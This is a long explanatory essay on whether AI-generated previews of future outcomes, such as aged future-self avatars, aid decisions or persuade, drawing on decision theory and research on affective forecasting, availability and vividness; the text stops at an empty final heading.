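# AI-generated previews of possible futures: decision aids or persuasion

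## What an AI preview of an outcome is, and what a choice needs from it

An AI-generated preview is a picture, video, voice or conversation that depicts a specific outcome of a choice as if it had already happened. Patients can see their own bodies after an operation they have not yet agreed to, shoppers can see themselves in a coat before they buy it, and residents can see their own street without cars. Some previews can also hold a conversation. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for people aged 18 to 28 who were facing a major decision. For example, a student torn between medicine and engineering uploads a photograph and a voice recording and fills in a questionnaire about her life. She then meets a woman thirty years older with her face and voice, pictured in a lab coat at a clinic. The woman introduces herself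 as the student's future self, and the student can ask about her career, family and regrets.

After seven minutes of conversation, the student may have a better idea of what she would be getting into. She hasn't learned how many people who start where she is reach that outcome, though she may feel that she has.

### Forecasts, decision aids and persuasion

A forecast gives the probability of each of several outcomes. For example, it might give the number of students out of every hundred starting on a path who will qualify, change course or drop out. Anyone with records of past forecasts and outcomes can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated chances match what happens. Things given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A preview contains no probabilities, so its calibration can't be checked. At most, one can compare the picture with what later happens.

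Previews are more vivid than most forecasts. Vividness here means how concrete, detailed, personal and emotionally engaging a message is, apart from its content. A preview that shows the viewer as a contented doctor of 50 has much the same content as the statement "Some doctors are content at 50", but it is far more vivid. Poonsiriwong and colleagues use the word more loosely. Their "evaluative vividness" includes what the avatar says about its achievements and finances, which is part of the content.

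A preview is one-sided if it covers one option only, or only the good outcomes of an option.

A preview's purpose is separate from what it depicts. A decision aid sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps people weigh them by their own values. It works if people end up with the option that suits them, whichever that is. Persuasion aims at a particular option and works if people take it. MIT News' *AI simulation gives people a glimpse of their potential future self* raises a clear case of persuasion, in which a company could show a potential customer an older self whose great success in life came from buying its product. Another clear case is a career-advice app, imagined by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, that has partnerships with certain employers and generates its most vivid future selves for those employers' jobs, although its users might well believe that the decision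 was all their own.

A bank's preview is harder to classify as a decision aid or persuasion, because the same image could be either, depending on the customer. *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that bank customers who saw artificially aged avatars were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. The bank chose the image and presumably gains from the deposits, and an old face gives no information about fees, returns or how much money retirement requires. A customer with expensive debts might do better to pay those off first. But many people want to save and put it off because their older self seems like someone else, and the image may help them do what they already wanted.

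### How software makes a preview

The talking doctor has three ingredients: an edited photograph, a cloned voice and a life story that a language model has continued.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues aged their participants' photographs with Nano Banana, Google's image editor, then animated the results with a program called LivePortrait so that the face appears to listen and talk. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how a similar editor works. The task is written as p(x | y, c), the probability of each possible picture x given a photograph y and a written instruction c. The researchers collected millions of training examples that relate one picture to another. Training blends a finished picture x (in compressed form) with random noise ε in some proportion t, giving (1 − t)x + tε, and adjusts a neural network until it can predict the difference ε − x from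 the blend, the photograph and the instruction. The trained network can then estimate the direction towards the picture from any point between noise and picture. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and takes small steps in that direction, typically using 50 to 250 runs of the network. A compressed version of the model needs far fewer runs and produces a picture in three to five seconds.

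The starting noise is random, and different noise gives a different older woman, each of whom fits the photograph and the instruction. *RAGE* (2026), which concerns the same family of methods, therefore describes the output as a sample from a conditional distribution.

A voice-cloning system takes a recording of a speaker and a new sentence, and produces that sentence in the speaker's voice. In the tests reported in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), the word error rate in English was about 1.5%. Developers also score how much the clone sounds like the speaker. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a network trained to verify speakers to turn each recording into a list of numbers, then measures how closely the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Both scores measure sound, so a clone can do perfectly on both while speaking a sentence that the speaker will never have reason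 to say.

A language model writes the preview's words by repeatedly picking the next fragment of text from a range of probable ones. *Future You* (2024) introduced the first system of this type. Its software put a user's survey answers into a fixed template that began with the user's youthful dreams and hopes, and the model continued the template into a memory, such as that of a retired biology teacher aged 60. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants what achievements, family life, finances and way of living they wanted to have in 30 years. They gave these hopes, which were the main input, and the participant's decision to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote a first-person memoir of a life in which the participant had chosen the option being previewed. The avatar drew on this memoir in conversation.

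Making such previews no longer takes a research team. In July 2026, Luk announced in *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* that paying users of Google's video editor could make an avatar that looks and sounds like them from a selfie and a short voice recording, and have it say whatever they type. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* includes a sample request for a picture of the user singing with an orchestra. A user can follow the same steps to make a picture of herself graduating from medical school.

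The results can be very hard to tell from real footage. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent clips of people speaking. Some clips were real and others came from seven recent video models. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips as real but only 52.6% of the generated ones as generated. The model most relevant to previews animated a single frame of a real person. Viewers identified its clips as generated 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called real clips fake (24.0%), so in effect they couldn't tell the difference. They caught the other models' clips more often, including about three-quarters of the clips from one model.

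Results from other tests vary. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged real and generated clips correctly 60% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports 85% accuracy for people judging still portraits, but those portraits came from older generators. For sound, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. It adds that combinations of video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone. A talking future self is such a combination. Someone who has ordered a preview already knows that it is artificial, so for her these tests measure how few noticeable flaws are left to remind her of that.

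### One plausible draw

It is tempting to take a preview as the computer's best guess. It isn't one, and better image quality will not make it one.

The main reason is that the image is conditioned on the outcome. The software that produced the student's older self was instructed to show her as a doctor, and the model filled in what a doctor of that age with that face might look like. It would produce a convincing picture of her as an astronaut just as readily. It doesn't estimate her chance of getting through medical school. To make a choice, she needs to know how probable an outcome is given an action, but the p in Batifol and colleagues' formula is the probability of a picture given an instruction.

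Even under a given instruction, the preview is only one of many possible results. MIT News notes that different answers to the questionnaire lead to a totally different conversation, and quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the designers, calling the simulation "not a prophesy, but rather a possibility". Adding detail makes a possibility easier to picture but less likely. The sample narratives that Poonsiriwong and colleagues print include fifteen published papers, tenure and morning coffee on a porch with a partner. If a story has ten such details, each with an independent 80% chance of coming true, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

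Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed their memoirs to portray how each option could turn out well, rather than to sample the whole range of lives that might follow. They describe the aim as the best realistic version of each path. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the team left out bad outcomes because research shows that imagining negative futures can increase distress. That is a fair consideration when the participants are young and anxious about a decision, but the omission makes every preview in the system one-sided, including those in the condition where people met a future self for each option.

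Drawing more samples would not fix this. A thousand generated futures for the student would show how often the model writes each kind of story when given her hopes and an instruction to be positive. Someone would have to check those frequencies against the lives of real people who made the same choice before they could serve as a forecast.

### The two estimates behind a choice

Decision theory has a standard way to write down what a choice requires. For each action a, list the possible outcomes o, estimate how likely each is if one takes the action, p(o|a), and how good each would be, u(o). The expected utility of the action is the sum of the products:

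EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) × u(o)

The decision-maker then chooses the action with the highest total. People rarely do this calculation, but the formula separates two estimates that a preview tends to merge.

A preview can improve the second estimate. People make systematic errors in predicting their own feelings, and some of these errors come from picturing an outcome in too little detail. If the preview correctly depicts the night shifts or the size of a scar, the viewer can react to specific details, and her reaction is evidence about u(o). An avatar's statement that "I feel genuinely content with the rhythm of my days" is not such evidence, because a language model wrote it on request and nobody has felt the contentment it describes.

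The same preview can distort the first estimate, because an outcome may seem more likely once someone has seen it. In an invented example, a woman is deciding whether to leave her job. On a scale from 0 to 100, staying is worth 60 to her, with no uncertainty. Leaving has three possible outcomes. She then watches a preview of the best one, and her estimates of how likely each is change.

| Outcome of leaving | Worth | Chance before the preview | Chance after the preview |
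|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90 | 30% | 50% |
| Middling | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| Worst | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| **Expected utility of leaving** | | **54** | **66** |

Before the preview, leaving is worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 54, so she should stay. Afterwards it seems to be worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 66, so she leaves. Nothing about the job market, her savings or her abilities has changed. Half of that shift in the chances would have made leaving worth 60, the same as staying.

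Learning from the same preview that the best outcome is better than she had thought would not give her a good reason to leave if the chances stayed the same. Even if she raised its value to 100, the top of the scale, leaving would come to 57, which is still less than staying. In this example, a preview of the best outcome can therefore change her choice only by changing the chances she assigns. But if a preview of the middling outcome shows her, accurately, that an ordinary year after leaving would be worth 65 to her rather than 50, leaving rises to 61.5 and she is right to go. An observer who saw only that she watched a preview and then resigned could not tell whether she had a good reason. Experiments that count how many people switch options have the same problem.

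Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that systems show a future self for each option by default, and they expect this to avoid directional bias. It does stop a designer from leaving an option out. But if each preview shows its option at its best, the option with the wider spread of outcomes gains more, so showing both can still favour the gamble. In the example, staying is worth 60 whatever happens, so a preview of staying adds nothing to it, while the preview of leaving still adds 12 points.

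The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose view Science News reports, does not accept that hard choices have this form. She argues that in a truly hard choice neither option is better, yet the two are not equal. They are "on a par", and more information will not settle the matter, so the person has to commit to one kind of life. If Chang is right, there may be no utilities that would rank the student's two careers, and the sum cannot decide between them. The chances still matter on this view, because it is hard to commit to a path while mistaken about where it usually leads. Chang's planned chatbot includes an exercise on how each option might play out for better or worse.

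Separating the two estimates makes the bank's aged avatars somewhat easier to judge. Most customers of working age will grow old, so a picture of an old face cannot make them overestimate that chance by much. If the picture changes what they do, it is more likely because it makes them care more about a person they will almost certainly become. The image of the doctor in the lab coat shows a success that many who try for it never reach, so it could make viewers overestimate their chances by a lot.

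## Predicting feelings: imagining an outcome against asking someone who lived it

A preview can improve a person's estimate of how good an outcome would be only if seeing the outcome more clearly helps her predict how she will feel about it. Psychologists call this prediction affective forecasting. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) argue that many questions about the future are questions about future feelings: people want to know whether they will marry or have children because they expect these things to affect their happiness. Wilson and Gilbert have spent much of their careers documenting how people get such predictions wrong. They have also tested an alternative to imagining an outcome, which is to ask someone who has lived it.

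### A profile against a stranger's rating

In 2009 Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Wilson published a speed-dating experiment in *Science*. Each of 33 female undergraduates predicted how much she would enjoy a five-minute date with one of eight men, then went on the date. Some of the women based their prediction on the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to *Time* gave details such as his age, height, hometown and favourite film. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with the same man. After predicting, each woman received the other kind of information too, so all of them had both before the date.

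National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that seeing a stranger's rating cut the gap between the women's predicted and actual enjoyment of a date by about half. Yet three-quarters of the women thought the profile would have helped them more for the date they had just had, and 84% thought so for a future date.

The women who read the men's profiles expected too little of the dates, whereas flattering profiles should have made them expect too much. This suggests that the rating helped partly because women learned from it that these dates were more fun than they sounded, which they could also have learned from a forecast based on past outcomes.

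Every woman had seen the rating before she met the man, which may have affected how much she enjoyed meeting him. If a stranger's high score made her readier to enjoy herself, her enjoyment would have moved towards the score, making predictions based on it more accurate than they would otherwise have been. The sample was also small.

A second experiment, with 88 students, had a similar result. Each student wrote a story, which they believed someone would use to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The other half learned only how one earlier student had felt about being labeled type C, the unflattering type. The researchers then gave everyone the type C result. Predictions based on the earlier student's reaction were off by 63% less than those based on the descriptions. When Gilbert described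 the experiment to 63 other students, most expected the full descriptions to be more useful.

Econlib (2004) quotes Gilbert on a similar contrast between a holiday brochure and a random traveller's report. People predict their own enjoyment of an island better from the report, because the brochure prompts them to imagine the island and they imagine it inaccurately. An AI preview of the island would do the same thing as the brochure, but much more effectively.

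### Why imagination misleads

The impact bias is the general error of overestimating how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect one's feelings. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted a rating of 3.89 two months after one. Students whose relationship had ended within the past two months reported 5.42, slightly above the 5.27 reported by those who had never had a breakup. Predictions about good events were much more accurate. Single students predicted a rating of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in new relationships reported 5.91.

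One cause of the impact bias is focalism, the tendency to think about one event and leave out everything else that will be going on. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Wilson and others asked college football fans how a win or a loss would affect their happiness over the following days. The fans overestimated both the effect and how much they would think about the game. Those who first filled in a diary of the hours they would spend on classes, meals and friends made more moderate predictions, although some of the error remained.

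David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found the same thing in judgements about where to live. In 1998 they asked students in the Midwest and in southern California to rate their own satisfaction with life or that of a student like themselves in one of the two regions. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but both expected the student in California to be more satisfied. People comparing the two places think of the weather, which people living in California don't think about for most of the day.

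Immune neglect is a separate cause, and it applies to bad outcomes. People are good at making the best of a disappointment, for example by finding reasons why they never wanted the job or noticing faults in the person who left. The 1998 paper calls these habits the psychological immune system, and immune neglect is the failure to foresee their effect. In its best-known study, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent post. Their predictions for the first five years averaged 5.90 if they got tenure and 3.42 if they didn't. Among former assistant professors who had received their decision within the past five years, actual happiness averaged 5.24 for those who got tenure and 4.71 for those who didn't. The predicted gap was about two and a half points, while the actual gap was about half a point. For years six to ten, the predictions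 were roughly right.

This famous result rests on complete answers from only seven people who had recently failed to get tenure. Gilbert and colleagues themselves advise caution about the small gap. They also note that the professors who would have taken failure hardest may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have minded less.

The tenure study also doesn't show why the predictions were wrong. Two other studies in the same paper come closer. In the first, voters in the 1994 election for governor of Texas made predictions about themselves, and the researchers telephoned them a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate were happier than they had predicted. They had also unexpectedly come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, even though he had not yet taken office. In the second, a laboratory study, students received an unflattering personality assessment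 from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. The program's assessment should be easier to explain away, but across the laboratory studies, people's predictions took no account of how easily they could dismiss the bad news.

Projection bias concerns the state a person is in when she makes the prediction. People know that their tastes will change, but they expect too little change. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) had office workers choose a snack for delivery the following week. Among those who would receive it just after lunch, 42% of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin later put the idea in a formula. If s is a person's state now and s′ her state when the outcome arrives, then

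predicted u(o, s′) = (1 − α) × u(o, s′) + α × u(o, s)

where α runs from 0, for someone who predicts perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes that she won't change at all. Suppose a quiet job in a small town would be worth 70 to a woman at 50, but seems worth 30 to her at 20. With α at one half, she will predict 50. A beautifully made preview of the town still reaches her at 20.

### How large is the impact bias?

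Levine and colleagues think psychologists have exaggerated how badly people predict their feelings. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine's team suspected that people answer the first question by predicting how they will feel about the event. If so, the study compares that prediction with a report of their general happiness.

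Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, 394 students who had a favourite candidate predicted how happy they would be just after a victory for Barack Obama. Afterwards, some said how happy they were in general, and others said how happy they were about Obama's election. In the first group, John McCain's supporters were happier than they had predicted by 1.44 standard deviations, and Obama's supporters were less happy than predicted by 0.48. In the second group, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the question about the election. In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of students who answered the general prediction question said they had taken it to be about the election.

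The team then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They sorted the results by what researchers had asked after the event, and when.

| Question after the event | Timing | Average overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | After a delay | 0.80 |
| How do you feel in general? | Immediately | 0.16 |
| How do you feel about the event? | After a delay | 0.37 |
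| How do you feel about the event? | Immediately | −0.01 |

Only the first of these figures differed reliably from zero. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis omitted studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and included conditions designed to reduce the bias. Their corrections raised the second-to-last figure in the table from 0.37 to 0.53, and the last from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

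Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, objected that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded individual studies without a consistent rule. They added that, on either side's figures, the overestimate is largest when people are asked the general question after a delay. In a new experiment, they gave people a short summary of a newspaper article about the death of a child and asked how bad the full article would make them feel. The predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and answered at once averaged 4.33, which was not reliably lower. Those who watched a neutral video for two minutes between reading and answering averaged 2.93.

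That experiment helps resolve the dispute more than the argument over coding does. People predicted the feeling fairly well but misjudged how soon something else would displace it. Levine's team accepts that focalism is real and that people underestimate how fast they adapt. Later work mostly fits this reading. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) found that people predicted the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration. But *Be optimistic or be cautious?* found moderate overestimates of how people would feel about the outcome of an offer they had made. In its larger study, 96 participants expected to rate their feelings at 6.94 if their offer succeeded, but they reported 6.34.

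The usefulness of a preview depends on which feeling matters to the choice. Levine and colleagues argue that people often choose by how intense an experience will be, and are often right to, as with concerts, holidays and visits to the dentist. Someone watching a preview of a concert can predict that intensity quite well. But a career lasts for decades, and a doctor spends much of that time not thinking about being a doctor. A viewer's first reaction to seeing herself in a lab coat is therefore a poor guide to how she would feel over those years, even if it is exactly how she would feel on the day she qualified.

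### What a richer picture adds

A preview can correct an error that Gilbert and colleagues call misconstrual, which is picturing the wrong event. In their example, "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly through a congenital defect or suddenly in a fire. A student who imagines medicine only as treating grateful patients would learn from an accurate preview that doctors also do paperwork. But a preview can also cause misconstrual, because it shows one version of the event, and people tend to forget that the version they have in mind is one of many.

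Focalism and immune neglect come from what a person leaves out when she imagines an outcome. A sharper image of the clinic gives the student more details of the clinic to think about, but it still leaves out her friends, her commute and her ability to adapt. Better previews may well make focalism worse, though this is an inference from older experiments, none of which used an AI preview.

A report from someone who has lived an outcome reflects the things that imagination leaves out, even if it doesn't list them. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes a demonstration of this by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson. Participants learned that they would receive a prize and then do a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, arguably because they imagined the prize and forgot about the tedium. Those who knew only how an earlier participant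 had felt at the end, a rating that already reflected the tedium, predicted accurately.

A designer could try to restore some of what is missing. Walsh and Ayton cite research on predictions about illness in which exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced the error, while exercises that broadened people's focus did little. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) makes the related point that people who try to imagine being blind imagine becoming blind instead. By this reasoning, a preview of an ordinary day ten years into a job should mislead less than a preview of the first day.

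Walsh and Ayton's experiments suggest that reports from people who lived an outcome lose much of their influence when shown alongside a preview. They asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine a diagnosis and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read a description of kidney failure and dialysis, another learned only that ten people with an unnamed condition reported an average happiness of 6.5, and a third got both. People who saw only the patients' rating made the happiest predictions, those who saw only the description made the least happy ones, and those who saw both came in between. Even people who saw only the rating predicted that they would be less happy than the patients were. In a later study, changing the number of patients in the sample did not make people trust the rating more.

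Nobody in these experiments developed kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to treat the patients' rating of 6.5 as the right answer. Patients may also use the word "happy" differently after a year of dialysis. Still, if reading a paragraph about dialysis weakens the effect of a rating, watching a film of oneself on dialysis could weaken it further, so a line of statistics under such a video may have little effect.

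A talking future self complicates the contrast between imagining an outcome and asking someone who lived it, because it speaks in the past tense about how things turned out, as if reporting from experience. People discount a stranger's report largely because they think they are different from the stranger, and an avatar with the viewer's own face and voice removes that reason for doubt. The viewer may therefore trust it more than she would trust a real 50-year-old doctor, who has the experience the avatar lacks.

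### When tastes differ

The main objection to relying on other people's reports is that what pleases one person may make another miserable. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert answers that people "mistakenly believe that everyone is remarkably different from everyone else". Nearly everybody prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and people tend to live among others who share their tastes. Gilbert's team later told the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work, that strangers' reports were as useful as friends' reports, although people expected friends' reports to be better. The team found the same neglect of other people's reports in a Korean sample.

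But Gilbert concedes in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that other people are a poor guide where their reactions vary widely. Suppose people's enjoyment of some outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of σ. Someone who predicts her own enjoyment from one random stranger's rating will typically be off by √2 × σ, or by √(1 + 1/n) × σ if she uses the average of n strangers' ratings. Suppose also that her own imagination is typically off by 20 points. If σ is 10, one stranger's rating is typically off by about 14 points, so it is a better guide than her imagination. If σ is 25, one stranger's rating is typically off by about 35 points and the average of a million ratings by about 25, so her imagination is the better guide. Asking more people can't get the typical error below σ, because she will still differ from the average.

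σ is probably small for a five-minute date with a pleasant student and large for a career in surgery, a move to a remote village or a religious vocation. How it feels to have a child may be even harder to predict, if some experiences cannot be known beforehand at all.

Reports about large choices also come from a selected group. Practising surgeons wanted to be surgeons, got through the training and stayed, unlike the women in the speed-dating experiment, who did not choose their dates. People who left surgical training in the third year are harder to find. A student who asks only practising surgeons whether they like surgery will therefore get an answer that overstates how much she is likely to enjoy it, even if they answer honestly. Patients' stories in medical decision aids raise the same problem.

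Reports can still help when tastes differ, if they show the spread as well as the average. If 60 of 100 people who entered a profession rate their lives at about 80 and the other 40 rate theirs at about 30, the average of 60 describes almost none of them. The student needs to know which group she would be in. If the two groups differ mainly in how they cope with night shifts, an accurate preview of a night shift could help her find out.

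## Does imagining or seeing an outcome make people choose it?

People may also choose an outcome simply because they have pictured it. The best-known evidence is a field experiment on cable television, which W. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter published in 1982. Cable was still new to many American homes. Visitors went door to door and told some householders about its benefits, such as a wider choice of programmes and evenings at home without the cost of petrol and a babysitter. They asked other householders to imagine themselves enjoying the same benefits. When the householders could later subscribe, about 20% of those told about the benefits did so, compared with about 47% of those asked to imagine them.

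*Subscription leaflets don't work, they lack imagination* (2015) advises broadband companies to replace leaflets with salespeople who ask customers to imagine how good the deal would be. The post comes from Propaganda for Change, a student project at the University of Warwick.

Gregory and colleagues' explanation was that once someone has pictured herself in a scene, it comes to mind more easily, so it seems more likely to happen, and she acts accordingly. In other experiments in the same paper, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

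That explanation fits an arrest better than a cable subscription, because a householder chooses whether to subscribe. Picturing a Friday night at home may instead have shown her that cable was worth more to her than she had thought. We can't tell from the subscription rates which explanation is right, or whether the extra subscribers were glad a year later that they had signed up. The script that asked people to imagine having cable also addressed the householder directly, while the other described what cable could do for people in general.

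### Judging chances by ease

An earlier experiment isolates the effect of imagining an outcome on how likely people think it is, because participants could hardly influence the outcome. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

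Carroll then had 93 students imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game. The two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ, so the effect is less general than the election result suggests. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event made much the same predictions as those who only imagined it.

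Carroll's explanation was the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman described it in *Availability* (1973) after experiments with 877 people. For example, more English words have K as their third letter than as their first, but people tend to think the opposite because it is easier to search for words by their first letter. The shortcut often works because common things are usually easier to recall, but it can mislead people when other factors affect recall.

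A person considering a new career has no memories of it, so she has to construct a story about it. Kahneman and Tversky called this the simulation heuristic, in which people judge an outcome by how easily they can imagine events leading to it.

Trying to imagine an outcome can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the hard-to-picture symptoms judged themselves less likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about it.

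AI previews remove the difficulty of imagining an outcome. When a student struggles to picture how she would become an astronaut, her difficulty is at least a rough sign that few people become astronauts. She loses that sign when software generates the picture for her.

### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Previews also have to be specific. A sentence can state that a café survived, but a video must show a particular café with particular customers, and usually hints at why it did well. As with the life story of ten details, such additions can't make the whole more probable. The general principle is the conjunction rule:

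P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that even professionals can judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They asked forecasters at a conference for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. One group judged the suspension alone and gave an average of 0.14%. Another judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension and gave an average of 0.47%. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. But the invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the scenario easier to believe.

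Suppose 100 people open cafés in seaside towns. Ten of the cafés get an enthusiastic review in a national newspaper, and eight of those ten are still open five years later, as are 32 of the other 90. A new café therefore has a 40% chance of surviving, but only an 8% chance of both getting such a review and surviving. Yet a film in which a critic visits, queues form and the owner is still there five years later may seem more convincing than the bare statement that the café survived. Viewers probably respond to how well the review explains the success, since 80% of reviewed cafés survive, and overlook how rare such reviews are.

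A detailed story can improve someone's estimate of how likely an outcome is if it shows a common way of reaching that outcome that she had overlooked. A would-be café owner who had thought only of summer visitors might learn that winter trade from locals keeps many cafés open, and she would be right to raise her estimate of success. But she would also need an equally detailed account of how cafés fail, or she would correct her estimate in only one direction.

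### How much does vividness persuade?

By 1980 many psychologists expected vivid information to have more influence than dull information, partly because people remember it better. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". They did not rule out an effect outside the laboratory, where vividness might matter more because people have other messages competing for their attention.

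Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often makes no difference, but noted that it can make attitudes more or less favourable. They proposed that vivid material brings more related information to mind, which may count for or against the product. A woman who sees a vivid picture of herself on a yacht might think of sunlight, or of being seasick last summer.

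The belief that vivid messages are more persuasive may come partly from asking people what they find persuasive. In two 1988 experiments, Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues found that people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. So if people rate a future-self avatar as vivid after talking to it, that doesn't show that it influenced them.

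A later analysis was more favourable to vividness. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. Each experiment compared a vivid message with a duller one, for example a photograph with a scientific diagram or a personal story with statistics. On average, the vivid messages moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations further in the direction they argued for, and intentions 0.39 further. An effect of 0.31 would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 62nd.

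These results depend heavily on a few experiments, although Blondé and Girandola call them strongly reliable. Without the outliers, the averages fall to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. Individual results range from −0.46, where vividness backfired, to 2.22 in a comparison of a personal story with statistics. The analysis also left out experiments that reported no significant effect without giving the figures, which probably makes the averages too high.

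Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes when the topic was pleasant, when people remembered more of the message and when the message prompted more favourable thoughts. The last two findings are based on eight and six experiments, respectively. Personal stories had a larger effect on intentions than other kinds of vividness. Experiments that compared words with pictures showed no special advantage. If this holds for previews, the avatar's life story may persuade people more than its face does.

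### Imagining and seeing compared

The cable experiment tested the effect of telling people to imagine an outcome, whereas a preview shows them one. Ceylan, Diehl and Wood (2023) examined both in *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing*, an analysis of four decades of research on imagining pleasant purchases and activities, such as a holiday, a new car or a healthy snack.

| What researchers compared | Average effect on intentions and behaviour, in standard deviations |
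|---|---|
| An instruction to imagine, against no instruction | 0.23 |
| A good still picture, against a poor one or none | 0.16 |
| Picture and instruction together, against either alone | 0.25 |
| A moving or interactive picture, against a good still one | 0.40 |

The first two effects did not differ reliably, and together they averaged 0.19. On the same scale, the cable result is about 0.7. An average effect would have raised subscriptions from 20% to about 26%, but subscriptions rose to 47%. The cable experiment is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens, even if it contains no errors.

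Most of the studies asked people what they intended to do. The 32 results on actual behaviour averaged 0.13, with a margin of error from −0.20 to 0.45, so they are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. Health research is somewhat more encouraging. *Imagery interventions in health behaviour* combined 26 studies and found an average effect of 0.23 on behaviour, slightly more than on intentions (0.19) or attitudes (0.12). People who imagine themselves exercising often want to exercise already, so imagining it may help them act on a choice they have made.

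The figure of 0.40 for moving and interactive pictures is the most relevant to AI previews. It comes from 20 results, in which people could, for example, turn a jacket around on the screen or see a dish on their own table through a phone. Some of the effect may come from what shoppers learned about the product, such as what the back of the jacket looks like. A video of a future career doesn't show a real object that viewers could learn about in this way.

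### When vivid material gets in the way

Vivid material can distract from the argument it is meant to support. In a 1993 experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, students who heard a recorded editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than those who heard it in abstract language. Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful details had interfered with careful listening.

Later researchers made the plausible proposal that vividness helps when it illustrates the main point and harms when it draws attention to something else, but Blondé and Girandola found no reliable difference when they compared experiments of the two kinds. In a preview of a medical career, for example, a striking scene of a night shift would illustrate the point, while the sight of the viewer's own wrinkles might distract her from it.

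Pictures can also make people less keen to buy an experience by limiting how far they imagine it for themselves, according to a 2019 study by Emily Powell and Alixandra Barasch cited by Ceylan and colleagues. For example, a photograph of a car may show a colour the viewer dislikes, when she could have imagined the car in her favourite. A personalised preview avoids some of this problem by using the viewer's own face and stated hopes.

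Repeatedly imagining an outcome can make people more or less inclined toward it. Imagining something about once a week had a much larger effect than a single session, although only ten results support this. When people imagined eating a food many times in one sitting, they wanted it less, much as they would after eating a lot of it. A user who generates thirty pictures of herself in the same dress in one evening may tire of it.

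### AI-made messages

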